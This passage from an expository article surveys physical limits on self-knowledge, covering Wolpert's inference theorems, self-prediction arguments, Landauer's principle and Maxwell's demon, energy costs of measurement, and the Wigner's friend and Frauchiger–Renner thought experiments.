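Wolpert proves that if there are at least three possible histories, then for any quantity there is a device that infers it. However, no single device can infer every quantity. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* wrongly reports that there are some quantities that no device in a universe can infer.

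The proof that such a device exists shows less than it seems to. The proof uses two histories in which Γ has different values, and a device that answers "no" in both. Whatever value is asked about, Γ has a different value in at least one of these histories, and the device has a setup that occurs only in that history, so its "no" is correct. The proof also shows only that suitable functions X and Y exist, and it may be physically impossible to build the device they describe.

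In a 2008 *Nature* article, quoted in *A theory of "almost" everything is the best we can do* (2008), the physicist Philippe Binder concluded that the universe "cannot be fully understood by any single inference system" inside it. According to Scientific American, he also suggested that physicists looking for unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". The theorem does not support this suggestion, because it limits the questions a device can answer about what happens in a universe, and a physicist could know all the laws without being able to answer every such question. *UH Hilo's Binder explains the "Theories of almost everything" in Nature* (2008), from the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, claims that the work could affect most major laws of physics, but a theorem that holds under any laws gives no reason to revise them.

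The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that he had always found it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He added that spelling out the assumptions is often useful. Wolpert calls the proof of the first theorem almost trivial, but his results about several devices are less obvious.

### Two devices that infer each other

The first theorem allows one device to infer the answer of another. Under the second demon theorem, two devices cannot both infer each other if their setups are independent, meaning every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices "distinguishable".

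Suppose Bob and Alice are two devices with two setups each, and the table shows whether their answers are the same or opposite:

| | Alice in setup 1 | Alice in setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob in setup 1** | Same | Same |
| **Bob in setup 2** | Opposite | Opposite |

Bob can infer Alice's answer by using setup 1 for "Is Alice's answer yes?" and setup 2 for "Is Alice's answer no?". Alice cannot infer Bob's answer, because she would need one column that is all "same" and another that is all "opposite", and each column contains both.

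Adding more setups would not help. If Bob has a row of "same" and Alice has a column of "opposite", the row and column share a cell, where Alice's and Bob's answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

The argument fails if the setups are not independent. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, and their answers are always the same in one position and always opposite in the other. Each device can then infer the other.

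Three devices can infer each other in a circle when any two of their setups are independent, but Wolpert proves that they cannot when all three setups can vary independently. For an example of the possible case, suppose each setup is 0 or 1 and the third is the exclusive-or of the first two. The first and second devices give the same answer when the first setup is 0 and opposite answers when it is 1. The second setup determines in the same way whether the second and third devices agree, and the third setup determines whether the third and first agree. These requirements are consistent because the number of disagreements around a circle of yes/no answers is always even, and the exclusive-or rule makes the number of 1s among the setups even too.

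### Strong inference

In weak inference, Alice only has to answer questions about Bob's actual answer, so she might not be able to work out what he would say in each of his setups. Wolpert therefore defines a stronger relation, strong inference. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for each of his setups and each of the two questions about his answer, she has a setup of her own that puts him in his and guarantees that she answers the question correctly. Wolpert compares her to a universal Turing machine, which can carry out the computations of any other Turing machine.

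The requirement that Alice control Bob's setup makes sense if, for example, she is testing a weather program by giving it data and working out what forecast it will produce. Her choice of data then counts as part of her own setup.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. Suppose Alice and Bob could:

1. Alice has a setup, A, that guarantees that her answer is the opposite of Bob's.
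2. Bob has a setup that puts Alice in A and guarantees that his answer is the same as hers.
3. When Bob uses this setup, their answers have to be both opposite and the same, which is impossible.

At most one device in a universe can therefore strongly infer all the others, since two such devices would have to strongly infer each other. Wolpert jokingly calls this part of a "monotheism theorem". He told the mathematics magazine Plus that "there cannot be two gods, both of which can perfectly observe everything".

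A finite computer also cannot strongly infer a copy of itself. For each of the copy's setups, the computer would need at least two of its own, one for each question about the copy's answer. A computer with a million setups would therefore need at least two million. Wolpert treats the same computer at two different times as two devices. If it works the same way both times, the two devices are copies of each other, so a finite computer cannot strongly infer its past or future self.

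### Inference with probabilities

The second theorem is much weaker if devices only have to be right most of the time. Wolpert scores a device on each question by the probability of a correct answer minus the probability of a wrong one, using the best setup for that question. The device's accuracy is its average score. Perfect inference has an accuracy of 1, and answering by tossing a fair coin has an accuracy of 0.

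Suppose Bob's and Alice's answers are the same when both are in setup 1 and opposite otherwise. Each is in setup 2 for 2% of the time, independently of the other. For "Is Alice's answer yes?", Bob uses setup 1 and is right 98% of the time, a score of 0.96. For "Is Alice's answer no?", he uses setup 2 and is always right, a score of 1. His accuracy is the average of the two scores, 0.98, and so is Alice's.

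Perfect mutual inference is still impossible, because all four combinations of setups can occur. But the combinations that cause errors are rare, and both accuracies approach 1 as the 2% shrinks towards zero. Wolpert uses a similar example with sixteen histories to prove that both accuracies can come arbitrarily close to 1 for some probabilities, although not for others.

A strict limit applies again if each device has two setups that are independent and equally likely. Wolpert shows that the product of the two accuracies is then at most 1/4. If Bob and Alice are each in setup 2 half the time, each answers one question perfectly and the other no better than chance. Both accuracies are 1/2, so their product is 1/4. In the earlier table, where Bob infers Alice perfectly, her accuracy is 0, because in either of her setups his answer is equally likely to match hers or be the opposite.

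Wolpert says that statistical independence restores the limit on mutual inference, but the even split is also needed. The setups in the 2% example are independent too, yet the product of the accuracies is about 0.96.

Wolpert also compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since both limit a product. The similarity is only formal so far, because his framework has no measure of distance or time, so it cannot describe position or momentum.

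Strong inference also guarantees less when accuracy is probabilistic. If Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob weakly infers the weather, Alice can weakly infer the weather too. But if Bob's accuracy about the weather is close to 1 rather than exactly 1, hers may be 0, because the setups in which she can reproduce his answers may be the rare ones in which he is unreliable.

### Recording an answer and inferring it

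The first theorem still allows a machine to record its own answer. The exclusive-or machine, which holds its answer in c, could copy c into a fourth bit, d, and anyone who read d would know what the machine had answered. The machine would still be unable to answer "Is c 0?" correctly, because it has to reply using c itself.

It can answer this question if it replies with d instead. Suppose a switch makes d equal to c in one position and the opposite of c in the other. Then d can correctly answer both "Is c 1?" and "Is c 0?", and with the same switch c can answer both questions about d. The second theorem allows this because both setups include the switch.

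For Wolpert, an observer must be able to use a record to answer questions about the event, so correlation alone does not count as observation. A scientist who watches a video of a falling tree does not observe the fall if the video is encrypted in a way she cannot undo.

Weak inference can also require much less than a record. Suppose the setup of the exclusive-or machine consists of both a and b, so that choosing a setup fixes the complete state. To get a correct answer to "Is the state 110?", someone can put the machine in state 000, where c is 0 and means "no". State 000 also works for the questions about 011 and 101. For "Is the state 000?", they can use 110, where c is also 0. The machine therefore weakly infers its complete state, although it cannot infer c, which is part of that state. Wolpert notes that a device can infer two quantities together without being able to infer each one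 separately.

Wolpert later proposed a stricter standard, which he calls physical knowledge. To know that the sky is blue, Bob must be able to ask whether it is blue and answer "yes", and to ask whether it is any other colour and answer "no", while the sky stays the same. Both demon theorems still hold, because physical knowledge requires weak inference.

Under this definition, a machine cannot know its present complete state if that state includes the question it is set up to answer. Setting it up to answer a different question would change its state, so it could not answer all the necessary questions about the same state. This does not rule out a correct record of the state.

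### Self-aware devices

A device can weakly infer a quantity without registering which question it is answering. Wolpert calls a device "self-aware" if it also has a question function, Q, which gives the question it registers as the one it is answering. Every question must be able to occur with either answer. Self-awareness in this sense does not imply consciousness. One example is a computer together with the scientist who programs it and has the question in mind.

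A self-aware device with ten yes-or-no questions has twenty combinations of question and answer. It would need at least twenty questions to ask about each combination, as in "Did you consider question 5 and answer no?" The same problem arises with any finite number of questions, so no such device can ask everything about its own questions and answers, let alone answer correctly.

The same counting applies to two devices. If Alice has ten questions, Bob needs at least twenty to ask about all her combinations. He then has at least forty combinations of his own, too many for Alice to ask about with her ten questions. This result does not require independent setups, unlike the second demon theorem.

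Wolpert also proves that for any device there is a self-aware device whose answers the first device cannot check. In the proof, the self-aware device is right exactly when the first device labels it wrong. Aerts's theorem involves a similar contradiction, but with a single observer judging its own observations.

### Earlier arguments about self-prediction

Philosophers had debated self-prediction for decades before Wolpert's work. Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine governed by classical physics cannot fully predict its own future. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a prediction about a person's future cannot include the effect of that person learning it.

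Wolpert rejects MacKay's claim because engineers routinely calculate the effects of feedback. He points to adaptive control theory and to Bellman's equations, a method for planning a series of decisions. To see why he is right, suppose a driver's journey takes 20 + p/2 minutes when she is told it will take p minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes would be wrong, because she would take 35, but a forecast of 40 minutes would be correct even though she hears it. Wolpert also considers parts of the argument in Popper's later book *The Open Universe* formally meaningless.

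For some systems, however, no prediction can be correct if the system is told it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green and a red light that flashes red if it receives the prediction "green", and green if it receives "red". Such a box would be easy to build and could be completely deterministic. The philosopher Michael Scriven had discussed similar behaviour in 1965.

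Wolpert's first theorem rules out predicting the box. If a predictor has to answer "Will it flash green?" and the box receives the answer, the box flashes green exactly when the answer is "no", so the question amounts to "Is your answer no?". An onlooker who keeps her prediction from the box doesn't have this problem.

Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee successful prediction, because no part of a universe can have all the information it would need. Under Newton's laws, any list of past events is compatible with different futures, since objects not on the list might exert forces that change what happens. The list determines the future only if it is complete, and an observer inside the universe can never establish that it is.

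In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so influences that have not yet reached an observer can affect events in the observer's future. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael extends her conclusion to every physical theory.

Her explanation applies to any prediction that outside influences could upset, whether or not anyone reveals the prediction. It matters less for a well-isolated machine over a short time, when those influences are small. Wolpert's theorem, by contrast, covers only certain questions, but a predictor would fail on those even with complete information.

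Another possible explanation is that gathering enough information would take too much energy or release too much heat. Ismael thinks any such obstacle would have to be made precise and doubts that it could fully resolve the puzzle.

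## The energy cost of keeping records of one's own states

In principle, a system needs no minimum amount of energy to record its own state in blank memory, but it does need one to clear that memory for reuse. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

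The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the principle in 1961. His colleague Charles Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that it holds because the basic laws of motion never send two different microstates to the same one. Resetting a bit sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so the difference between the two cases has to survive in the microscopic state of the machine or its surroundings. It usually ends up there as heat.

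### One cycle of the Szilard engine

Leo Szilard's 1929 version of Maxwell's demon shows where the cost arises. A cylinder holds a gas of one molecule, which the surroundings keep at temperature T.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. It measures which side the molecule is on. Its memory changes from a blank state to L or R.
3. It uses the record to attach a pulley on the correct side, and the molecule pushes the partition to the far end. The gas absorbs heat from the surroundings and does kT ln 2 of work.
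4. It removes the partition. The gas is back in its original state, but the memory still holds L or R.
5. It resets the memory to blank, which costs at least kT ln 2.

The demon therefore makes no net gain. If it could skip the last step and still repeat the cycle, it would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Measurement can occur without dissipating energy because, like the copying step of the three-bit machine, it is reversible. Running the copying step backwards clears one of two copies, also without dissipation, if they are certain to be identical. The demon could clear its record this way just after measuring. Once the molecule has moved, the record no longer matches anything, and the demon has to erase it, which dissipates energy.

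Norton and his fellow philosopher John Earman described a demon that seems to avoid erasure. It follows one program if the molecule is on the left and another if the molecule is on the right. The second program ends by changing the memory from R to L, which is reversible because the memory always holds R at that point. Bennett replies that both programs then return to the same first instruction, which merges two logical states into one and so dissipates as much energy as erasing a bit.

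### A system that logs itself

A machine that regularly copies its working memory into a blank log can in principle do so without dissipating energy, but each entry uses up blank memory. When the log is full, the machine has to stop recording, overwrite old entries or export them to another system. Overwriting dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit if the entries are random and no other copy exists. Exporting uses up the other system's blank memory, so the two systems together are subject to the same limit.

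A separate problem is that each entry changes the complete state, as it did for the computer that listed its own memory. Suppose the machine also copies the existing log into each new entry to capture these changes. With one gigabyte of working memory, the first entry takes one gigabyte, the second takes two and the third takes four. After ten entries the log fills 1,023 gigabytes, and the latest entry still does not describe itself. This regress would continue even if recording used no energy.

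The regress also adds little to the minimum energy cost. Most of the log consists of repeated copies, which the machine can clear by reversing the copying. If the machine is deterministic and isolated, it can also clear every entry after the first, because the first entry and the machine's rules determine the rest. Bennett points out that any deterministic computation can run reversibly if it saves a copy of its input. Only new information, such as random data from a sensor, has to take up more space.

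### Zurek's accounts of the demon's memory

In *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Zurek includes the demon's records in the entropy by defining physical entropy as the sum of two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the observer's remaining uncertainty about a system. The second is the algorithmic information content of what the observer already knows, which is the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it.

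When an observer measures a system, the observer's record grows on average by about as much as the uncertainty shrinks. For example, an observer who knows nothing about 1,000 random bits is missing 1,000 bits of information. Reading them removes this uncertainty but leaves a record that typically takes about 1,000 bits to store. If the bits all happened to be 0, a very short program could reproduce them, but this is extremely unlikely.

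A demon with plenty of blank memory can extract work while putting off erasing its records. Zurek compares the blank memory to a cold object that absorbs heat. The memory eventually runs out, so the demon is using up a resource and does not violate the second law.

Compressing records can reduce the work needed to erase them. Suppose the partition in a one-molecule engine cuts off an eighth of the cylinder. In units of kT ln 2, the demon gains 3 units of work if it finds the molecule in the small part and about 0.19 if it finds it in the large part, for an average of 0.54. Erasing each one-bit record separately takes 1 unit, so the demon loses work on average. But most of the results are the same, so a long list of them can be compressed to about 0.54 bits per result. If the demon compresses the list before erasing it, the erasure takes only as much work as the demon gained.

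Zurek also considers a "demon of choice", which undoes every unprofitable measurement without dissipating energy and keeps only the profitable ones. After it undoes a measurement, its memory is blank, so it measures again, but the molecule is still trapped in the large part and the demon gets the same result every time. To have a chance at a different result, it has to remove the partition first, but then the molecule moves, and the demon can no longer undo the measurement.

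Jerome Rothstein drew broader conclusions from the link between information and entropy, claiming in 1951 that "all physical laws become relationships between types of information" (quoted in Norton 2026, *Too Good to Be True*). In *Thermodynamics and Some Undecidable Physical Questions* (1964), he argued that thermodynamics leaves some questions about the physical world without an answer. A minimum energy per bit limits how much a system of fixed size can record about itself, but it does not by itself make any question unanswerable, because a system with more energy and blank memory can record more bits.

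### Records of a logical state and of a microstate

The minimum energy needed to erase a record of a logical state is tiny. Erasing 80 gigabytes of random data (6.4 × 10¹¹ bits) at 300 K takes at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ joules.

Recording the microstate of a kilogram of silicon at room temperature would take about 7 × 10²⁵ bits, or about three bits per atom. This figure comes from the silicon's entropy, which measures how much information about its microstate is missing when only properties such as its temperature are known. Each missing bit adds k ln 2 to the entropy. Standard tables give silicon an entropy of 18.8 joules per kelvin per mole at that temperature, so a kilogram, or 35.6 moles, has an entropy of about 670 joules per kelvin.

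Erasing a record of the microstate of one kilogram of silicon at 300 K takes at least 300 × 670 joules, or about 200 kilojoules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in 100 seconds. The size of the memory is a bigger problem, because even at one bit per atom, it would need more than 3 kilograms of silicon to hold that record.

Engineers design computer memory so that small physical disturbances do not change its bits. A computer can therefore erase an old log entry and release the heat into its own case without changing the rest of its logical state. But the heat does change the motion of the computer's atoms, and so its microstate. Even without the no-cloning theorem, a machine that erased old data to make room for a new record of its microstate would change that microstate in the process, unless it could send all the heat elsewhere.

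*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes extending Landauer's principle to conserved quantities other than energy, such as angular momentum. The paper defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. It also suggests that an observer trying to record a black hole's microstate might cause the two to collapse together. This idea depends on a further hypothesis, which no experiment has confirmed, that gravity arises from limits on information processing.

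### Experiments and real chips

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle with a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. The average heat released came closer to Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer confirmed the limit more precisely. They also showed that similar manipulations that erased nothing could require almost no energy. These measurements include only the energy exchanged with the bead, and the equipment used far more.

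Ordinary computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The fast memory used with AI processors takes a few trillionths of a joule to transfer one bit, so overwriting 80 gigabytes takes a few joules, about a billion times the minimum. Bennett notes that some biological processes, such as the copying of DNA into RNA, are close to reversible in practice.

### The cost of memory that does not help prediction

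*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still et al., 2012) identifies a related energy loss in a system that responds to a changing signal. The system's memory is how much its state reveals about the signal's present value, and its predictive power is how much the same state reveals about the next value. When the signal changes, the average work dissipated is kT ln 2 for each bit of memory that has no predictive power.

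Suppose a bit c matches a signal bit almost perfectly, so its memory is about one bit. If each new signal value is a fair coin toss, c carries no information about the next one, and each step wastes about kT ln 2 of energy on average. If the signal keeps its value 90% of the time, c has about 0.53 bits of predictive power, and the loss falls to about 0.47 kT ln 2. If the signal never changes, the loss is zero.

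As in the Szilard engine, a correlation between two systems can be used to do work, but less work is available after one of them changes unpredictably. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, show that in simple models this loss accounts for all the wasted work when the signal driving the system changes very slowly. The system can waste more when the signal changes faster.

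A device that erases information while following a signal must release heat for its nonpredictive memory, in addition to the heat that Landauer's principle requires for the erased bits. It can therefore reach Landauer's minimum only if everything it remembers about the signal's present value helps to predict the next one.

Still and colleagues assume that the system does not affect the signal. Their result can apply to a machine that logs its working memory, if logging does not change how that memory behaves. It does not directly cover a machine that logs its complete state, because every new entry changes the state being logged.

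### The cost of an ideal quantum measurement

Bennett's dissipation-free measurement requires a blank memory. Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018), in *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*, point out that no one can prepare a perfectly blank quantum memory with finite resources, because the third law of thermodynamics rules out cooling a system to absolute zero with finite time and energy. At any higher temperature, a qubit meant to be in |0⟩ has some chance of being in |1⟩.

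They identify three properties of an ideal measurement:

- It is unbiased, meaning that each reading is as probable as the corresponding value was before the measurement.
- It is faithful, meaning that the reading always matches the system's value afterwards.
- It is non-invasive, meaning that the measurement does not change the probabilities of the values.

A measurement with finite resources cannot be perfectly faithful. It can be unbiased or non-invasive for every possible state of the system, but not both. Guryanova and colleagues require it to be unbiased, so that repeated measurements still give the correct average, and calculate how faithful it can be.

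If the pointer is a single qubit with a 99% chance of starting in |0⟩, its reading can match the system at most 99% of the time. With three such qubits, the limit rises to 99.97%, because at least two of them must start in the wrong state to cause an error. Cooling the pointer also raises the limit. In one example, the pointer consists of microwave qubits at room temperature, where the thermal energy is 30 times the energy difference between |0⟩ and |1⟩. A single such qubit could match the system only about 51% of the time.

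Perfect accuracy requires unlimited energy, unlimited time or precise control over an unlimited number of particles, but finite energy is enough for any lower accuracy. This does not contradict Bennett's account, which assumes the memory is already blank. But it means a self-logging system has to get its blank memory from somewhere, just as the observers in Gonda and colleagues' toy world need ready states from outside.

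Later work has identified other thermodynamic requirements for measurement. *A thermodynamically consistent approach to the energy costs of quantum measurements* (2024) finds that faster measurements take more energy, and describes a trade-off among duration, efficiency and energy. *Quantum detectors as autonomous machines* (Schwarzhans, Apollaro and colleagues, 2025) models a particle detector that runs without outside control and relates the quality of its measurements to the entropy it produces. *Universal tradeoff relations between resource cost and irreversibility of channels* (2025) proves by a different method that some perfectly accurate measurements need unlimited thermodynamic resources.

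Mohammady and Buscemi (2025), in *Thermodynamic closure of quantum measurements*, ask which measurements the laws of thermodynamics allow if no heat crosses a given boundary. If the boundary surrounds only the measured system, the laws rule out ideal measurements but allow some imprecise ones that leave every pure state pure. If the boundary also surrounds the apparatus, the laws rule out these imprecise measurements too. This stricter limit would apply to an isolated system that measures itself, because its apparatus is inside the boundary.

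### Norton's criticism of Landauer's principle

Norton rejects much of the standard account. He and Earman argued that Landauer's principle cannot add anything fundamental to the explanation of why Maxwell's demon fails. If the demon obeys the second law, that law already guarantees its failure. If it does not, only a new physical principle could stop it, and they see no independent reason to accept one. Bennett largely agrees, but defends Landauer's principle as a teaching aid because he thinks it corrects the mistaken belief that all information processing must dissipate about kT of energy.

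Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, argues that random thermal motion can reverse any step in a molecular-scale process. To make completion W times as likely as reversal, the process must create k ln W of entropy. Creating k ln 2 makes completion only twice as likely as reversal, and odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k. On this view, making a log entry also creates entropy, because copying is a physical process like any other.

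Bennett's answer relies on running computers very slowly. He describes machines whose parts move at random but drift towards the end of the computation, and he calculates that the energy they waste per step approaches zero as the drift slows. Norton objects that such a machine is like a gas expanding into empty space, which creates entropy even though it releases no heat.

*Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold 2020) gives a proof of Landauer's principle that accounts for random thermal motion by using average heat and work. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the average entropy created when the same procedure erases a 0 and a 1. Myrvold proves that e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If δ₀ and δ₁ are equal, each must be at least k ln 2, or about 0.69k. If erasing a 0 creates only about 0.29k on average, erasing a 1 must create at least about 1.39k.

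Norton's own formulas for the minimum energy needed for erasure, leaving random motion aside, satisfy the same inequality. Norton and Myrvold disagree about whether this minimum matters in practice. Myrvold argues that real processes can come as close to reversibility as one likes, while Norton argues that suppressing random motion always takes much more energy than the minimum. In his 2026 paper, Norton says that recent work, including Myrvold's, still neglects the problem of suppressing random motion.

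Norton also separates two kinds of erasure. In strong erasure, the surroundings end up in the same state whatever the bit was, and this always creates entropy. In weak erasure, the surroundings keep a trace of the old value, so the information has only moved. Suppose the horizontal position of Szilard's molecule represents a bit and its vertical position counts as part of the surroundings. Turning the cylinder by 90 degrees clears the bit but leaves its value in the vertical position. If we ignore random motion, Norton finds no minimum amount of entropy that weak erasure must create. A self-logging machine that uses weak erasure moves its log to another system, which will eventually run out of room.

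Norton also argues that the standard account wrongly treats two kinds of probability as the same. A molecule that is free to move around the cylinder spends half its time on each side, but a stored bit does not move, so a probability of 1/2 expresses only someone's ignorance of its value. If a stored bit is 0 with probability 0.9, the standard formula puts the minimum average heat of erasure at 0.47 kT ln 2, while Norton's analysis gives kT ln 2 for a memory whose two states are physically alike, whatever the probability. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) describes similar objections by other critics.

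Myrvold's proof needs only the probabilities that follow from how a system was prepared, whether they describe ignorance or motion. *In response to "A Hot Mess"* (Jordan and Manikandan, 2019) adds that Landauer's principle follows from basic thermodynamics and agrees with experiments. But the bead experiments cannot settle the dispute about the total energy needed, because they leave out the entropy that the controlling equipment creates.

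Even if Norton is right, the energy required does not prevent a computer from keeping a logical record of itself. Suppose recording each bit takes one step, with odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 against failure, which makes even a single error in 80 gigabytes unlikely. By Norton's formula, recording all 80 gigabytes would take about a ten-millionth of a joule at 300 K. This is about 50 times Landauer's minimum, but tens of millions of times less than existing memory chips use.

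## Wigner's friend: an observer whose memory can be undone

An observer with enough blank memory and energy to make a record can still lose that record without trace if someone outside controls everything the observer is made of. The standard example is a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. Wigner's friend measures a qubit in a sealed laboratory, while Wigner stays outside and uses quantum theory to describe the whole laboratory, including the friend.

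### Two descriptions of one measurement

Suppose the qubit starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The friend finds 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each, and remembers the result. Under the textbook rule of collapse, a measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so she describes the laboratory by one of two states:

|0⟩|saw 0⟩ or |1⟩|saw 1⟩

Here |saw 0⟩ covers her memory and everything else in the laboratory that depends on the result. Wigner applies the Schrödinger equation to the sealed laboratory and gets a superposition:

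(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2

The two descriptions agree as long as Wigner only asks the friend what she saw, since both give each answer a probability of 1/2. According to *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025), they conflict only when he measures the laboratory as a whole. If he tests whether it is in the superposition above, his description predicts "yes" every time, but a laboratory in either of the friend's two states would give "yes" only half the time.

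The friend can't perform this test on herself, because it acts on her entire memory, including whatever part would have to record the result. Albert's automaton avoids this problem only by leaving one register out of the test.

She can, however, send Wigner a note with the words "I have observed a definite outcome", as long as it doesn't reveal which one. The note is the same in both terms of the superposition, so it does not become entangled with the laboratory, and Wigner's test still gives "yes" every time. Brukner (2018), in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*, credits the idea to the physicist David Deutsch.

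Wigner concluded that the friend's consciousness collapses the superposition. *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* (2025) recounts his reasoning that the friend, if asked, would report having known the result before Wigner asked about it. Few physicists accepted this role for consciousness, and Wigner later gave it up too.

### Reversing the friend's measurement

The friend's measurement takes |0⟩|ready⟩ to |0⟩|saw 0⟩ and |1⟩|ready⟩ to |1⟩|saw 1⟩. Like the copying step of the three-bit machine, it can in principle run backwards. If Wigner reverses it, the qubit returns to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the friend's memory returns to |ready⟩, so nobody can then find out what she saw. Her note could survive the reversal, so she might later read that she once had a result.

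Reversal also makes Wigner's test easier, since he then only has to check whether the qubit is in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. If the friend's measurement had collapsed the laboratory to |0⟩|saw 0⟩, the reversal would leave the qubit in |0⟩, and it would pass the check only half the time.

According to a calculation in *Can quantum mechanics be considered consistent?* (2018), one escaped qubit entangled with the friend would spoil the reversal. One stray photon would likewise spoil the test for Albert's automaton. An isolated system that records its own state has no copy of that record outside itself, so an outsider could in principle undo the record. A copy kept elsewhere would protect it, but the system would no longer be isolated.

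Whether anyone could isolate a human-sized friend well enough is an open question. Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, considers a 4-kilogram cat in a superposition of two places 10 centimetres apart. After one second, a change in gravitational acceleration of about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared would turn a plus sign in the superposition into a minus. The gas around the cat is so much more sensitive that moving one hydrogen atom by a nanometre on the other side of the Milky Way would disturb it. Steane therefore objects to calling the problem merely technical, since nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow such control.

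### The friend's memory at two times

If Wigner measures the laboratory instead of reversing anything, the friend still has a memory afterwards. Allard Guérin, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A no-go theorem for the persistent reality of Wigner's friend's perception*, ask how this memory relates to what she saw before. They prove that three assumptions cannot all hold:

- What she perceives before and after Wigner's measurement has a joint probability, such as the probability of "0 before and 0 after".
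- The probabilities at each single time are those that the Schrödinger equation gives without collapse.
- The joint probability depends linearly on the qubit's starting state. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two preparations, for example, it is the average of the values for each.

An example shows the conflict. Suppose Wigner's measurement distinguishes these two states of the laboratory:

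(2|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√5 and (|0⟩|saw 0⟩ − 2|1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√5

1. If the qubit started in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the friend remembers 0 afterwards with probability 0.74. If it started in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the probability is 0.26.
2. For a general starting state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, consider the probability of "0 before and 0 after". It is zero if the qubit started in |1⟩. By linearity, it must then be proportional to |α|², because any term that depended on the sign between α and β would make it negative for some state close to |1⟩.
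3. In the same way, the probability of "1 before and 0 after" is proportional to |β|².
4. The total probability of remembering 0 therefore depends only on |α|² and |β|². It should be the same for the plus and minus states, which contradicts step 1.

The three assumptions are compatible if Wigner asks the friend what she saw, and her memory is certain to stay the same. They are also compatible if he tests for the equal superposition (|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2, but they imply that her memory changes to the opposite result half the time. They imply this even when the laboratory is already in that superposition and the measurement therefore leaves its quantum state unchanged.

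*Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory* (Polychronakos, 2024) considers a case in which Wigner measures only the friend's memory and leaves the qubit alone. If the friend then measures the qubit again, half the time she gets the opposite of the result she remembers. Polychronakos argues that she would feel nothing during Wigner's measurement, because her state is always a superposition of two clear memories and never includes a confused one.

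### The Frauchiger–Renner argument

The persistence theorem concerns one friend's own predictions. Frauchiger and Renner (2018), in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, derive a contradiction from several people's predictions about each other. They make three assumptions:

- **Q**: if quantum theory gives a result a probability of 1, a person can be certain of it, even when the measured system contains other people.
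- **C**: if Anna is certain that Ben, using the same theory, is certain of something, Anna can be certain of it too.
- **S**: nobody can be certain both that a measurement will have a given result and that it will not.

Despite the paper's title, Q does not require anyone to describe herself as a quantum system. It applies only to systems around her.

Anna and Ben are in separate sealed laboratories. Anna tosses a quantum coin that gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. She sends Ben a qubit in the state |0⟩ if she gets heads, and in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 if she gets tails. Ben measures whether it is 0 or 1. Seen from outside, the two laboratories are then in this state:

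(|heads⟩|0⟩ + |tails⟩|0⟩ + |tails⟩|1⟩)/√3

Ursula now measures Anna's whole laboratory and announces "ok" if she finds it in (|heads⟩ − |tails⟩)/√2, and "fail" otherwise. Wigner then measures Ben's laboratory and gets "ok" if it is in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and "fail" otherwise. All four know the procedure, and they can reason as follows:

| Person | Observation | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
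| Anna | Tails | Ben's laboratory will be in (\|0⟩ + \|1⟩)/√2, which is orthogonal to "ok" | Wigner will get "fail" |
| Ben | 1 | Heads would have given 0, so Anna got tails | Wigner will get "fail", because Anna is certain of it |
| Ursula | "ok" | The terms with Ben at 0 contain heads plus tails, which is orthogonal to her "ok", so Ben saw 1 | Wigner will get "fail", because Ben is certain of it |
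| Wigner | Hears Ursula's "ok" | Ursula is certain of "fail" | He will get "fail" |

But quantum theory gives a probability of 1/12 that Ursula and Wigner both get "ok". If they keep repeating the experiment, Wigner will eventually get "ok" after becoming certain of "fail".

In an earlier version, *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent* (2016), Frauchiger and Renner concluded that no consistent theory could both give each measurement a single result and agree with quantum theory at every scale. *Wigner and his many friends* (2019) describes how they moderated this claim. The published theorem does not show which of the three assumptions is wrong.

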